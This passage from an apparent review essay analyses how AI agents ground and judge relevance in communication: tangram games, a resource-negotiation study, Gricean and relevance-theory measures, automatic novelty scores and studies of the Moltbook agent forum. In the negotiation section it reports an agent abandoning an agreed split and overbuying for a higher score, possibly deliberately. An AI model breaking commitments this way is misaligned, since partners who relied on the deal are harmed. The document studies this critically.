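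An odds ratio divides the odds of one probability, p / (1 − p), by the odds of another. A rate of one turn in five is odds of 0.25. Dividing that by the human odds ratio of 6.85 gives odds of about 0.036, or a rate of roughly 3.5% in pseudo-pairs. Human partners were therefore much more likely than strangers to use each other's expressions, while agents used the same expressions whether or not they had played together.

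Both results should be read with some caution. The real human sessions averaged 78 rounds and the human pseudo-pairs fewer than 10, so real partners had many more chances to pick up each other's words. Trimming the real sessions to the matched rounds would make the comparison fairer. For agents, the measure could show almost no difference between real pairs and pseudo-pairs, because their turns averaged 59 words, compared with seven for people, and a turn that long will nearly always contain some shared expression. When Wang and colleagues tracked how much shared wording each pair produced over time, real agent pairs produced modestly more than pseudo-pairs in the middle rounds. Agents' shared history may therefore have had a small effect that the main measure couldn't detect.

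The finding that people shortened their messages more than agents did is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the pseudo-pairs. People used 47% fewer words the second time a piece was the target, while agents used 4% fewer. But the game didn't penalize long messages, so the agents had no incentive comparable to the time and effort people save by saying less. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models did develop short conventions when training rewarded both success and brevity. Their own experiment put no such pressure on GPT-5, so its result doesn't show that agents are unable to develop them.

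The study also tested only one model and took all the agents' boards from a single human session. Agent pairs met each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people, so they had less opportunity to form a pact.

Agents can exchange information without forming pacts. A guesser who considers all 20 pieces equally likely begins with log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of uncertainty, and the agents usually removed it with one description and one reply. Pseudo-pairs can help test whether particular partners developed similar wording, tone or structure, but they can't show whether a receiver learned anything from a message.

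### Agreements that agents don't keep

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a task in which agents have to act on what they've agreed. Two agents buy resources, such as wood, stone and gold, from a common supply. Each has three private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. Each can send up to five messages, and then they submit their purchases separately. If together they ask for more of any resource than the supply contains, both score zero. A game has four rounds.

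Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. They measured this by dividing the highest joint score by the sum of what each agent could have scored with the whole supply to itself. A ratio of 1 means that both agents can get their best result at once, and a ratio of 0.5 means that together they can reach at most half of that sum. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, some against copies of themselves and some against each other.

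The study has three baselines. In the solo baseline, one model sees everything and looks for the best joint purchase. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model had solved this way on its first attempt, so the solo success rate is 100% by selection. This excludes scenarios that were too hard for a model, although a model that succeeded once might not succeed every time. The aims also differed, since the game's instructions told each agent to maximise its own score.

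In the no-talk baseline, pairs of the same model bought resources without exchanging messages. When their goals conflicted most, they achieved 18.0% of the best possible joint score, compared with 63.2% when they could talk. Talking raised the score from 29.0% to 75.3% at a ratio of 0.8, and from 56.8% to 87.2% when the goals were fully compatible. It helped even with compatible goals because the agents still had to choose the same plan.

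Talking could have helped by revealing the projects or by letting the agents agree on who would buy what. The full-transparency baseline separates these two effects by showing both agents all six projects before they talk. Yao and colleagues ran 120 games with this baseline, using Qwen and GPT-5 mini.

| Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
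| Rounds that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds that reached the best joint score | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with an equal split that fell short of the best | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor but valid purchases repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with conflicting beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

A language model acting as judge produced the last two rows. When the agents could see the projects, they almost never had conflicting beliefs about the task, but they reached the best joint score no more often and abandoned about as many commitments. Missing information therefore explains only part of the gap for this pair, though other pairs might differ. In Yao and colleagues' figures for strong conflict, Qwen with Sonnet did worse than this pair (63.8% against 74.0%), although they describe this pair as the weakest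 mixed pair in that condition.

In one round, Agent B proposed to take two stone and eight wood and leave eight stone and two wood for Agent A. A accepted and bought exactly its share. B then broke the agreement by buying two stone and ten wood, which would have let it run its best project twice. Together they had bought twelve wood from a supply of ten, so both agents scored zero.

Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and report that B didn't mention the agreement in its private reasoning when it made the decision. But B assumed in that reasoning that A had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed". B seems to have remembered part of the conversation while it looked for a higher score. It may have forgotten the rest of the deal, or it may have knowingly risked breaking it.

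The same uncertainty affects the totals. The judge found an abandoned commitment in 41.7% of the rounds that exceeded the supply, but in only 7.4% of those that reached the best joint score. The label also covers one-sided statements, such as an agent saying it was "leaning toward" one resource before buying another, so some of these commitments were never agreements. The judge could also see how each round had ended, which may have made it more likely to find a broken promise in failed rounds.

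On 40 rounds that people had also labelled, kappa for abandoned commitments was 0.63, and the human labels included only eight positive cases. Across all eight labels, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.79, and six were below the 0.67 that Core and Allen required for even tentative conclusions. When a promise names a quantity, an analyst can compare it with the amount bought instead of using the judge.

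Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated failures of grounding from rational defection. Their results suggest self-interest may have played a part. Agents exceeded the supply in 24.7% of rounds when their goals conflicted most and in 6.9% when their goals were compatible. More conflict gives an agent more to gain from taking extra, although it also makes a workable plan harder to find. Asking each agent what the pair had agreed, just before it buys, could help separate misunderstanding from defection, because an agent that states the deal correctly and then breaks it has understood its partner.

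### Whether agents need less grounding than people

Agents may not need to ground their messages as people do. An agent's messages can stay in its partner's context, whereas speech fades and listeners forget. Clark and Brennan call this property reviewability, and they expect people to ground differently in media that have it, such as letters and email. Copies of one model also share their training, so one copy is likely to describe a shape in words that suit another.

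On this view, writing 60 words at once may have been the least collaborative effort for the tangram agents rather than a failure. They could produce a long description easily, while a clarifying question would have taken an extra turn. They needed fewer turns per solved round than people did, which fits this explanation.

One reply is that the agents did worse as the game went on, when a shared history should have been most useful. Wang and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure tripled with each standard deviation in round number. This is weak evidence of a grounding problem. All 45 sessions ended when an informant leaked a tag, and 45 rounds failed, so most of the failures were probably leaks. A leak breaks a rule, but it doesn't show that the guesser misunderstood. If the failed round is usually the last one in its session, that alone would produce part of the trend. A simpler comparison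 still shows an increase, from 24 failures in 648 rounds (3.7%) during the first 20 rounds of each session to 21 in 257 (8.2%) after that. Longer contexts may just have made the agents more likely to break the rule.

The broken commitments are a better reply, because they show that having a transcript doesn't ensure that an agent will act on what it contains. In the round with the extra wood, B ignored the agreement even though it was in B's context. İnan and colleagues argue that a context window alone may be too temporary a record of commitments, and that agents should keep an explicit list of what both have accepted.

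Shared training didn't reliably help in the negotiation either. When goals conflicted most, Sonnet paired with GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8% of the best joint score, compared with 63.7% for two Sonnet agents and 68.2% for two GPT-5 mini agents. Shared history had mixed effects. Clearing one agent's context after every round reduced the share of rounds in which the agents reached the best joint score by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but slightly increased it for Sonnet.

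Research on people also suggests that reading a conversation is a poor substitute for taking part in it. A partner can ask questions and signal confusion, so grounding theory predicts that partners will understand more than overhearers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) report that an earlier experiment confirmed this prediction. An agent that joins a team late and reads its log is in the overhearer's position, even if the log is complete.

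The objection is therefore persuasive about wording but much less so about commitments. Agents that can store and reread long descriptions may not need short private names, so the absence of such names is a poor reason to conclude that a team communicates badly. A broken promise is a more serious warning sign, whether the agent forgot it or chose to ignore it, because the agent's partner may already have acted on it.

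## Judging whether a message is relevant

An agent can understand a message and still have no use for it. A message is relevant if it changes what its receiver should believe or do by enough to justify the effort of processing it. Philosophers and linguists have described relevance in three ways, each of which suggests a different measure: as a rule that cooperative speakers follow, as a balance between what a listener gains from a message and the effort of processing it, and as an improvement in the listener's decisions.

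### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of a conversation requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
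- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

The same expectations apply to practical jobs. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. If they are mixing a cake, they don't expect the helper to hand over an oven cloth, though it might be useful later.

An analyst could turn the maxims into a checklist. In the outage example, B's praise in turn 2 fails on Relation, and A's repetition in turn 3 fails on Quantity because A says more than B needs.

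The person using the checklist still has to decide whether a message is relevant, which is the hardest judgement. Grice found it "exceedingly difficult" to say what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. In *Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange*, the linguist van Rooy (2003) criticises Grice's maxims as vague and objects that Grice treats speakers as fully cooperative. The agents in Yao and colleagues' resource game had partly conflicting goals, so that assumption wouldn't suit them.

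### Effects and effort

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) argue that listeners look for relevance because human cognition works that way, whether or not speakers follow conversational maxims. They define a message as relevant to a person at a particular time if it has a positive cognitive effect, meaning that it makes a worthwhile difference to that person's picture of the world. The message may strengthen an assumption, or lead the person to revise or abandon one. The most important effect is a contextual implication, which is a conclusion that follows from the message and the context together but from neither alone. False conclusions don't count as positive effects.

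A message is more relevant when it has greater effects and takes less effort to process. In one of Wilson and Sperber's examples, Mary dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and asks her host what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat" because it supports all the same conclusions and more. It is also more relevant than the statement that either the host is serving chicken or seven squared minus three is not 46, which is logically equivalent but would require Mary to do arithmetic to learn what is for dinner.

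B's disk report in turn 4 gives A a contextual implication, because A needs both the report and its own log to infer that the backup job stopped the service. The repetition in turn 3 has no effect if B already believes A. If B had doubted the first statement, the repetition might have strengthened B's confidence in it and so been relevant.

An analyst could apply the theory by listing the true conclusions that a receiver can draw only after a message, and recording how much text the receiver had to read and generate to reach them. But Wilson and Sperber doubt that all effects and effort can be measured in numbers, and describe relevance as comparative. The relevance of two messages is easy to compare when they have similar effects or take similar effort. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing between two versions of the same message than for ranking every message in a transcript.

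### The value of a better choice

For van Rooy, the relevance of a message depends on a decision that the receiver has to make. The message is worth the value of choosing after learning it, minus the value of choosing now. One way to value a choice is by its expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability, which *Relevance of Communicative acts* applies to cooperative problem solving:

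EU(a) = Σ P(w) U(w, a)

V(M) = max EU(a | M) − max EU(a)

Here P(w) is the probability of world state w, U(w, a) is the payoff from action a in that state, and "max" selects the best available action.

Suppose that naming the right cause of the outage scores 1 and naming a wrong one scores 0. The highest expected score is then the probability of the most likely cause. The table shows how each of the first four turns changes that probability.

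| Turn | Message | Receiving agent | Gain | Outside reader | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: not the network | B: 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | B: praise, and a call for care | A: 1/2 to 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 to 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | A: not the network, again | B: 1 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 to 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | B: the disk passed its check | A: 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 |

These are the gains from the messages the agents actually sent. An experimenter can also calculate the expected gain before turn 1 by averaging over what A's log might show. B would know the cause either way, so B's expected gain is also 1/2. The outside reader has a one-third chance of hearing A name the network, in which case the reader would know the cause, and a two-thirds chance of being left with two possible causes. The reader's expected payoff after hearing from A is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The expected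 gain is 1/3, twice the reader's gain from the actual message.

In this example, the messages that carry information are also the ones that improve a choice, but for a different decision, a message can carry information without improving the choice. Suppose the agents only have to decide which team to call, and one storage team handles both disks and backups. A has already ruled out the network, so it will call the storage team whatever B reports. The disk report still gives A 1 bit of information about the cause, but it can't improve A's decision. Van Rooij (2009), the same linguist with a later spelling of the name, argues that payoffs should generally count when measuring the value of questions and answers.

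However, payoffs are a poor measure of how relevant a partial answer is. In one of van Rooy's examples, a choice depends on whether John and Mary are both sick, and someone says that John is. Most people would find that relevant. Suppose that each is sick with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and that the right choice has a payoff of 1 and the wrong one 0. Before any message, the chance that both are sick is 1/4, so the receiver can assume they aren't and expect a payoff of 3/4. After the news about John, the chance rises to 1/2 and the expected payoff falls to 1/2, so the message has a value of −1/4. A later message that Mary is sick too would have a value of +1/2, so its sender would get all the credit.

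Even the expected gain in payoff from asking about John is zero, although the answer provides an average of 0.31 bits about whether both are sick. If both are sick, learning that John is sick reduces the receiver's log loss from 2 bits to 1. Agents that pool their facts gradually are likely to send many messages like this. Analysts should therefore report log loss alongside the payoff, or value a whole series of messages together.

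The result also depends on how the receiver makes decisions. Van Rooy considers a cautious receiver who picks the action whose worst outcome is best. In an example with three actions and three possible states, this receiver can guarantee a payoff of 2. Learning that one state is impossible raises the guarantee to 5, so the message is worth 3. By this rule, A's report in turn 1 is worth 1 to B but nothing to the outside reader, who could still name the wrong cause. True information never has negative value under this rule.

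### Testing the maxims in a building task

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested whether breaches of Grice's maxims predict failures in a team of agents. Three agents called directors each see one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks, which is up to three layers high on a three-by-three grid. A fourth agent, the builder, doesn't see the target. All four see the board. In each of 20 turns, the directors send instructions, and the builder places a block, removes one or asks for clarification. Some games begin with part of the structure already built.

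VanderHoeven and colleagues first tested agents that could all see all three views. A lone builder finished with 92–93% of the structure complete, and a team with 40–46%. These figures include the blocks that were there at the start, so the lone builder added 62–64 percentage points and the teams added 10–16.

Communication may not account for the whole gap, because the lone builder also had a tool that listed three legal moves towards the goal at each step. The team's builder had a different tool, which estimated how much each director's instruction would help. Teams scored about 6–9 points higher with this tool when the directors could see only their own sides.

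The study calls an instruction fully actionable if it meets two conditions. First, everything it states must be true of the director's private view, and at least one thing it states must not already be true of the board. Second, the builder must be able to recover the director's information in full, which means that this ratio must equal 1:

recoverability = |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D − W)|

U is the set of facts in the message, D is the set of facts in the director's private view, and W is the set of facts already true of the board. Bars around a set mean the number of facts in it. The numerator is the number of facts in the message that match the director's view. The denominator is the number of facts that are either in the message or still missing from the board.

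The first condition corresponds to Grice's maxims of Quality and Relation, so false or irrelevant instructions should make moves fail. The second corresponds to Quantity and Manner, so padded, incomplete or ambiguous instructions should lead to moves that are legal but wrong. VanderHoeven and colleagues call any breach of these maxims "flouting". Grice used that word only for blatant breaches, which often imply something the speaker hasn't said, whereas these agents were mostly making mistakes.

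| Maxim | What counted as a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Errors in a block's colour, size or layer, as judged by a model | Accurate details went with better moves, but the correlation was only 0.06–0.07 |
| Relation | The builder followed a director whose side was already complete | Successful moves fell from 73% to 48% with one builder model and from 82% to 65% with the other |
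| Quantity | Longer messages | Almost no correlation with how good the moves were (−0.01) |
| Manner | Two instructions in one message | Success in removing blocks changed by less than 2 points |

The effect was clearest for Relation. But the builder chose which director to follow, and it may have followed an irrelevant instruction mainly in turns when the other directors' instructions were no better.

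The evidence on Quantity is weaker than VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest. They report that long messages significantly harmed the weaker builder, with a p-value of about 0.007. That value fits a correlation in their appendix between message length and failed moves, but the correlation is negative (−0.074), so longer messages were followed by slightly fewer failures. Length is also a crude measure of Quantity, since a long message may contain only what the builder needs.

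The study ranks Quality as the most damaging maxim to breach, followed by Relation, Quantity and Manner. It bases this order on statistical significance, but with well over a thousand moves, even a tiny effect can be highly significant. The case for Relation is stronger when judged by effect size.

### When repetition raises the score

The recoverability ratio is flawed as a measure because a director can raise its score by repeating something everyone can already see. If a director knows four facts, a, b, c and d, and a is already visible on the board, it still needs to communicate b, c and d. Saying "b" scores 1/3, which is one matching fact divided by three needed facts. Saying "a and b" scores 1/2, which is two matching facts divided by four facts. The first condition doesn't prevent this, because b is new.

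For the formal proof, VanderHoeven and colleagues refine the ratio by removing from the set of facts still needed any that agents have already stated. This doesn't change the scores of 1/3 and 1/2, because a was never in that set. With the refined ratio, a director can also raise the score by repeating earlier messages. If someone has already said b, then "c" scores 1/2 and "b and c" scores 2/3.

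VanderHoeven and colleagues defend the use of settled facts by arguing that they can anchor new ones. For example, a director may mention a block on the board to explain where the next one goes. That is a good reason not to penalise repetition, but it doesn't justify a higher score. Leaving public facts out of both the numerator and denominator would solve the problem, since "b" and "a and b" would then both score 1/3.

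Another problem is that a director scores 1 only if it states everything it has left to communicate. With an empty board, that could mean describing all nine cells in its view, although the builder can place only one block per turn. If each cell counts as one fact, a clear instruction about the next block scores 1/9. The short instruction would be better according to both Grice's maxim against saying too much and Wilson and Sperber's emphasis on effort.

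### Rating relevance with a rubric

Most conversations have no board that shows which facts are still missing, so researchers often ask people or models to rate relevance instead. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate contributions to TV debates and community meetings on three scales from 1 to 4:

- Novelty runs from repetition to a new idea or line of reasoning.
- Relevance runs from off-topic to directly on the topic. In a discussion of affordable housing, school choice would score 2 and zoning restrictions 3.
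- Implication scope runs from managing the immediate conversation to stating a universal principle.

In another version of the task, people gave each contribution one overall rating for how far it advanced the group's understanding. The raters saw the topic, a summary of the earlier discussion and the three previous turns.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works with ordered scales and more than two raters. Alpha ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 across the scales and settings. Only the relevance ratings for TV debates came close to Core and Allen's minimum of 0.67 for kappa. Chen and colleagues calculated these figures after dropping 10 of the 88 raters for agreeing too little with the others. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about a message, though averages over many messages should be steadier.

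To see which of the three scales (novelty, relevance and scope) predicted the overall rating, the researchers compared statistical models by AIC, a score that penalises poor fit and extra predictors, so lower is better. For the TV debates, AIC was 472.6 with word count alone, 416.6 with all three scales added and 416.0 without scope. The community meetings gave a similar result, with 643.3 for word count alone, 564.1 with all three scales added and 564.5 without scope. Novelty was the more useful predictor in the debates, and relevance in the meetings. Someone rating agents' messages could probably leave out scope, unless the agents are discussing public policy.

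The overall rating is only an impression of progress, and doesn't show whether anyone learned anything. Its correlation with length was 0.70, almost as high as its correlation with the best automatic measure (0.73), which counted updates to a list of claims. A person who speaks for longer has often said more, but an agent can produce long messages with very little content.

GPT-5's overall ratings differed from the average human rating by about half a point. Individual people differed from the other raters by about 0.65 points. This comparison favours GPT-5 because many sessions probably had only two human raters. In those sessions, each person was compared with just one other, while GPT-5 was compared with the average of both, which varies less.

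A rater also has to recognise implicit relevance. If A asks whether it can restart the service and B replies that the disk check is still running, B's reply is relevant because it implies no. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models a short summary of Grice's theory or relevance theory before asking about implied meanings. Accuracy rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. The summary of Grice helped most models more, perhaps because his theory appears more often in their training data. A similar summary might help a model that rates relevance, although the study didn't test this.

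### What the receiver knows and wants

Rubric ratings can miss what makes a message relevant to a particular receiver. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 rate contributions with the summary and previous turns, and again with only the topic. For the TV debates, removing the context changed the novelty ratings by an average of 0.76 points but the relevance ratings by only 0.15. Replacing the summary with the full transcript changed the relevance ratings by about as much (0.16). GPT-5 was apparently judging whether each contribution was on topic, which is much like what scores based on overlapping words measure. By that standard, A's report about the network would be just as relevant in turn 3 as in turn 1.

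As Wilson and Sperber and van Rooy use the term, relevance depends on what the receiver believes and what it is trying to do. B's call for care has no value if A's only task is to name the cause, but it might have value if A is about to restart a server. A transcript may not show A's beliefs or goals, and an agent may also have instructions or files that the analyst hasn't seen.

An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by setting the payoffs and asking each agent for its forecast and intended action before and after a message. It is best to ask a separate copy of the agent, so that the questions don't affect the conversation. An analyst who has only the log must make assumptions about beliefs and payoffs, so it makes sense to check whether the same messages come out as valuable under several plausible sets of assumptions.

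Effort is also different for a model. A person spends time and attention on a message and may give up if it seems too hard. A model uses computation to read and reason about the message, and the arithmetic in the dinner example would take a current model very little computation. The model in Chu and Shen's test got more from the same compressed table when it was allowed more reasoning.

Measures of effort designed for human readers may not apply to agents. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) draws on relevance theory to count rhetorical devices in essays, on the view that elaborate writing takes effort to read and its content should justify that effort. But a list of three grand adjectives may tire a person without making a message any harder for a model to use.

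For agents, a more direct measure is the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) that the receiver reads and generates before making its choice. Studies should report this number next to the gain in payoff. Dividing the gain by the number of tokens would produce a single score, but that score could be the same for a short message with a trivial benefit and a long one that prevents a serious mistake.

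## Scoring novelty and topicality from the text

An experimenter can ask agents for forecasts only while the agents are running, and people can label only a small part of a log with millions of messages, so researchers analyze large logs with scores that a program can compute from the text. Most of these scores measure novelty, meaning how much of a message is new to the conversation, or topicality, meaning how closely a message matches the one it responds to.

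The crudest score is message length. *Information Exchange*, a documentation page for a toolkit that analyses team chat, defines its score as a message's word count minus the number of first-person pronouns. The toolkit's developers warn that this measures quantity rather than quality.

### Five automatic scores

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a single word is a 1-gram and a pair of neighbouring words is a 2-gram. The simplest novelty score is the share of a message's n-grams that haven't appeared before:

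novelty = |G(m) − G(T)| / |G(m)|

G(m) is the set of distinct n-grams in the message, G(T) is the set in all the earlier text, and the minus sign removes the n-grams that are in both.

Compression gain works on the same principle. Programs that shrink files replace repeated strings with short references, so a message that repeats earlier text adds little to the size of the compressed conversation:

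gain = [C(T + m) − C(T)] / C(m)

C is the size after compression. The gain is close to 1 for a message unlike anything before it and close to 0 for a copy. A language model's probabilities can give a more sensitive version of this score, in bits.

For topicality, a program can compare the words in a message with those in its parent, the message it responds to. It first drops stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "did", and then calculates the Jaccard similarity:

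J(m, p) = |W(m) ∩ W(p)| / |W(m) ∪ W(p)|

W is the set of remaining words, so J is the number of words the two messages share divided by the number that appear in either. Messages on the same forum will share some vocabulary even when one isn't a reply to the other, so the program subtracts from J the message's average overlap with randomly chosen parents. The result is called specificity.

Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning instead of word overlap. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The program measures the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, then subtracts the average for random parents as before. This method can recognise synonyms, but "the disk passed its check" and "the disk failed its check" will usually have similar embeddings even though they report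 opposite results.

The most expensive option is to have a language model judge each message. The model can use context and recognise spam, but researchers need to check its ratings against human ones, as they would with dialogue-act labels.

### Word novelty in the six turns

Suppose A's first message in the outage example was "The network did not cause the problem." The table gives possible wordings for the next three turns and two alternatives. Each score counts distinct words.

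| Message | New words | Worth to the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 2: "Great point, but we should be careful." | 7 of 7 (100%) | 0 |
| Turn 3: "Again, the network did not cause the problem." | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0 |
| Turn 4: "The disk passed its check." | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 bit |
| Turn 3 as a paraphrase: "Connectivity wasn't at fault for this outage." | 7 of 7 (100%) | 0 |
| Turn 4 as "No", in reply to "Did the disk fail, yes or no?" | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 bit |

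The score correctly ranks the disk report above the repetition, but it ranks B's praise above both. A paraphrase of turn 1 scores 100%, although B already knows the content. The answer "No" scores zero because the question contained that word, even though the answer lets A determine the cause. If A had asked only "Did the disk fail?", the same answer would have scored 100%.

Word overlap has the opposite problem. Turn 4 shares no content words with turn 3, so it scores zero for topicality. Turn 3 scores 1 against turn 1 if the program treats "again" as a stopword.

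### Interaction Theater

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, launched in January 2026. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle combined three public datasets from the forum's first three weeks, with 800,730 posts and 3.5 million comments from 22,651 agents. They couldn't see the agents' prompts or models, so they relied on the text.

In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post, when compared with 10 random posts. Only 5% of all comments were replies to other comments. The researchers also measured novelty in 20,000 posts that had at least five comments:

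| Position in the thread | New words | New word pairs | Compression gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd comment | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| 5th | 63% | 84% | 63% |
| 10th | 45% | 69% | 50% |
| 15th | 32% | 54% | 39% |
| 30th | 10% | 18% | 13% |

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 2,000 comments. It classified 28% as spam, 22% as off-topic, 17% as self-promotion and 13% as substantive. On scales from 1 to 5, the average comment scored 1.85 for responding to its post and 1.78 for adding information.

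Individual agents did vary their wording. Shekkizhar and Earle used a compression-based distance to compare pairs of comments by the same agent, and 67.5% of agents scored at least 0.8, where 1 means the comments have almost nothing in common. However, they rejected the same distance as a measure of relevance because it is unreliable for texts as short as a typical comment (22 tokens), and that objection applies to this result too.

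### How far the forum results hold up

The fall in novelty is weak evidence that agents repeated each other's ideas. As text accumulates, a new comment is more likely to reuse earlier words, even if its point is new. Under Heaps' law, a rule of thumb from linguistics, vocabulary grows as a power of text length. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured average exponents of about 0.6 in conversations between language models. With that exponent and comments of equal length, the share of new words in the k-th comment is roughly k^0.6 − (k − 1)^0.6. This gives 21% for the 15th comment and 16% for the 30th, compared with the 32% and 10% observed on Moltbook. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a large fall would be normal.

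A shuffled-thread baseline would be a better test. The analyst replaces each comment with one of similar length from another thread, as with pseudo-pairs, and recalculates the curve. If novelty falls faster in real threads than in shuffled ones, comments in the same thread have more in common than comments from different threads. Some of that difference would still come from staying on the subject, which requires reusing words.

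The figures for late comments also come from an unusual set of posts. Shekkizhar and Earle's averages imply that about 350,000 posts had any comments, and only 5% of those had more than 24. At most about one in nine of the posts they could have sampled for the curve had a 30th comment. Very long threads may be especially repetitive. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that, over 61 days of Moltbook data, 0.16% of posts held 52.8% of the comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots.

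The 65% figure needs a similar correction. Of the sampled comments, 56% shared no content words with their post. The rest of the 65% presumably shared a few, but no more than they would with random posts. Embeddings showed that 29% of the comments with no shared words were meaningfully closer to their own post than to others. That still leaves about 40% of all comments with neither shared words nor a clear similarity in meaning.

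Some of those comments may have had nothing to respond to. Ayan found that 62.8% of Moltbook posts were short strings of code for creating or claiming crypto tokens, and that these posts attracted about 16% of the comments. A comment can hardly share vocabulary with a string of code, and Shekkizhar and Earle don't report removing such posts. Their three weeks of data included 9 February, when token operations made up 96% of 371,221 posts.

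The reported 28% spam rate is not an estimate for the whole forum either, because the researchers chose 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity. Spam made up 32% of the zero group and 43% of the negative group, which implies about 5% of the high group. If the high group represents the 35% of comments that had some distinguishing vocabulary, the rate for the forum would be between 23% and 29%. The 28% may therefore be close, but comments with only slightly positive specificity could well include more spam than the high group.

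The judge's ratings may also be unreliable. On 200 of the comments, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same category as Sonnet 66.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.557, which is below Core and Allen's minimum. No people rated the comments, and two models from one developer may make the same mistakes. The judge's responsiveness ratings correlated with specificity (0.56 for word overlap and 0.59 for embeddings), but selecting so many high-specificity comments probably strengthened those correlations.

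### Relevance without conversation

Later studies support the finding that agents rarely converse, but they disagree about how relevant the comments are. Ayan measured an average embedding similarity of 0.182 between comments and their posts, compared with 0.117 for random pairs. Ayan concludes that agents read what they respond to and calls this "drive-by relevance". The average could equally come from a minority of very relevant comments among many generic ones, which would also fit Shekkizhar and Earle's data. Neither result shows whether a comment contained anything new to its readers.

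Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report more pessimistic results in *Form Without Function*. They used a model trained on debates to classify how comments related to the posts they replied to. It labelled 34.2% of comments as supporting the post, 0.01% as disagreeing with it, and 64.6% as having no argumentative connection to it. But a comment can be useful without arguing for or against the post. B's disk report neither supports nor contradicts A's statement about the network, so a classifier like this could group it with spam.

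Zerhoudi and colleagues also treat a word overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 3.2% between comments and posts as evidence that the comments are generic. But this measure is low whenever a short text responds to a long one. If a post has 100 distinct words and a comment uses 20 of them and no others, the score is 20%. The 3.2% means little unless it is compared with the overlap between the same comments and random posts.

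The lack of back-and-forth is clearer. *Interaction Theater* found that only 5% of comments were replies to other comments, whereas people reply to each other much more often. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compares five pairs of similar communities, in which such replies made up 66.3% of comments on Reddit and 6.4% on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues warn that Moltbook's interface makes deep replies hard to collect, so the Moltbook figures may be somewhat low. But Dube, Zhu and colleagues retrieved full comment trees every six hours for *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) and also found only about 5%.

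Reciprocity is the share of links between agents that go both ways. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found a reciprocity of 19.7% in the first three and a half days. Over longer periods, Ayan found 2.7% and Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, while the human platforms they cite range from 22% to 60%. The studies don't all define a link the same way. Holtz counts replies to comments, for example, while Ayan counts only comments on posts.

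An agent can learn from a post even if the post's author never responds, so low reciprocity doesn't rule out information passing in one direction. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, so a transcript can rarely show whether a comment changed the author's mind.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that about 82% of the words in a typical post were distinct, and that reciprocity was low. The share of distinct words doesn't show whether a post says anything new, because it doesn't compare the post with anyone else's. Short posts also tend to score high because they have few chances to repeat a word. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others, and a copied message can still have a varied vocabulary.

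### Causes in the agents' software

The pattern may result more from how people set up these agents than from how language models communicate. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at regular intervals. Dube and colleagues inspected the setup of one representative agent. Each time it wrote, its context contained about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and other background, so a typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the total. The software didn't automatically save what the agent read on the forum. A file the agent fetched at each visit contained instructions to "leave thoughtful comments" and to put engagement ahead of writing posts.

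An agent with no memory of a thread is unlikely to continue it, and an agent instructed to comment may do so even when it has nothing to add. Dube and colleagues classified 47.9% of comments as having little substance. A post takes up only a small share of the context, but this is weaker evidence because a model can give a short passage a lot of weight. The inspection also didn't test agents with better memory or different instructions.

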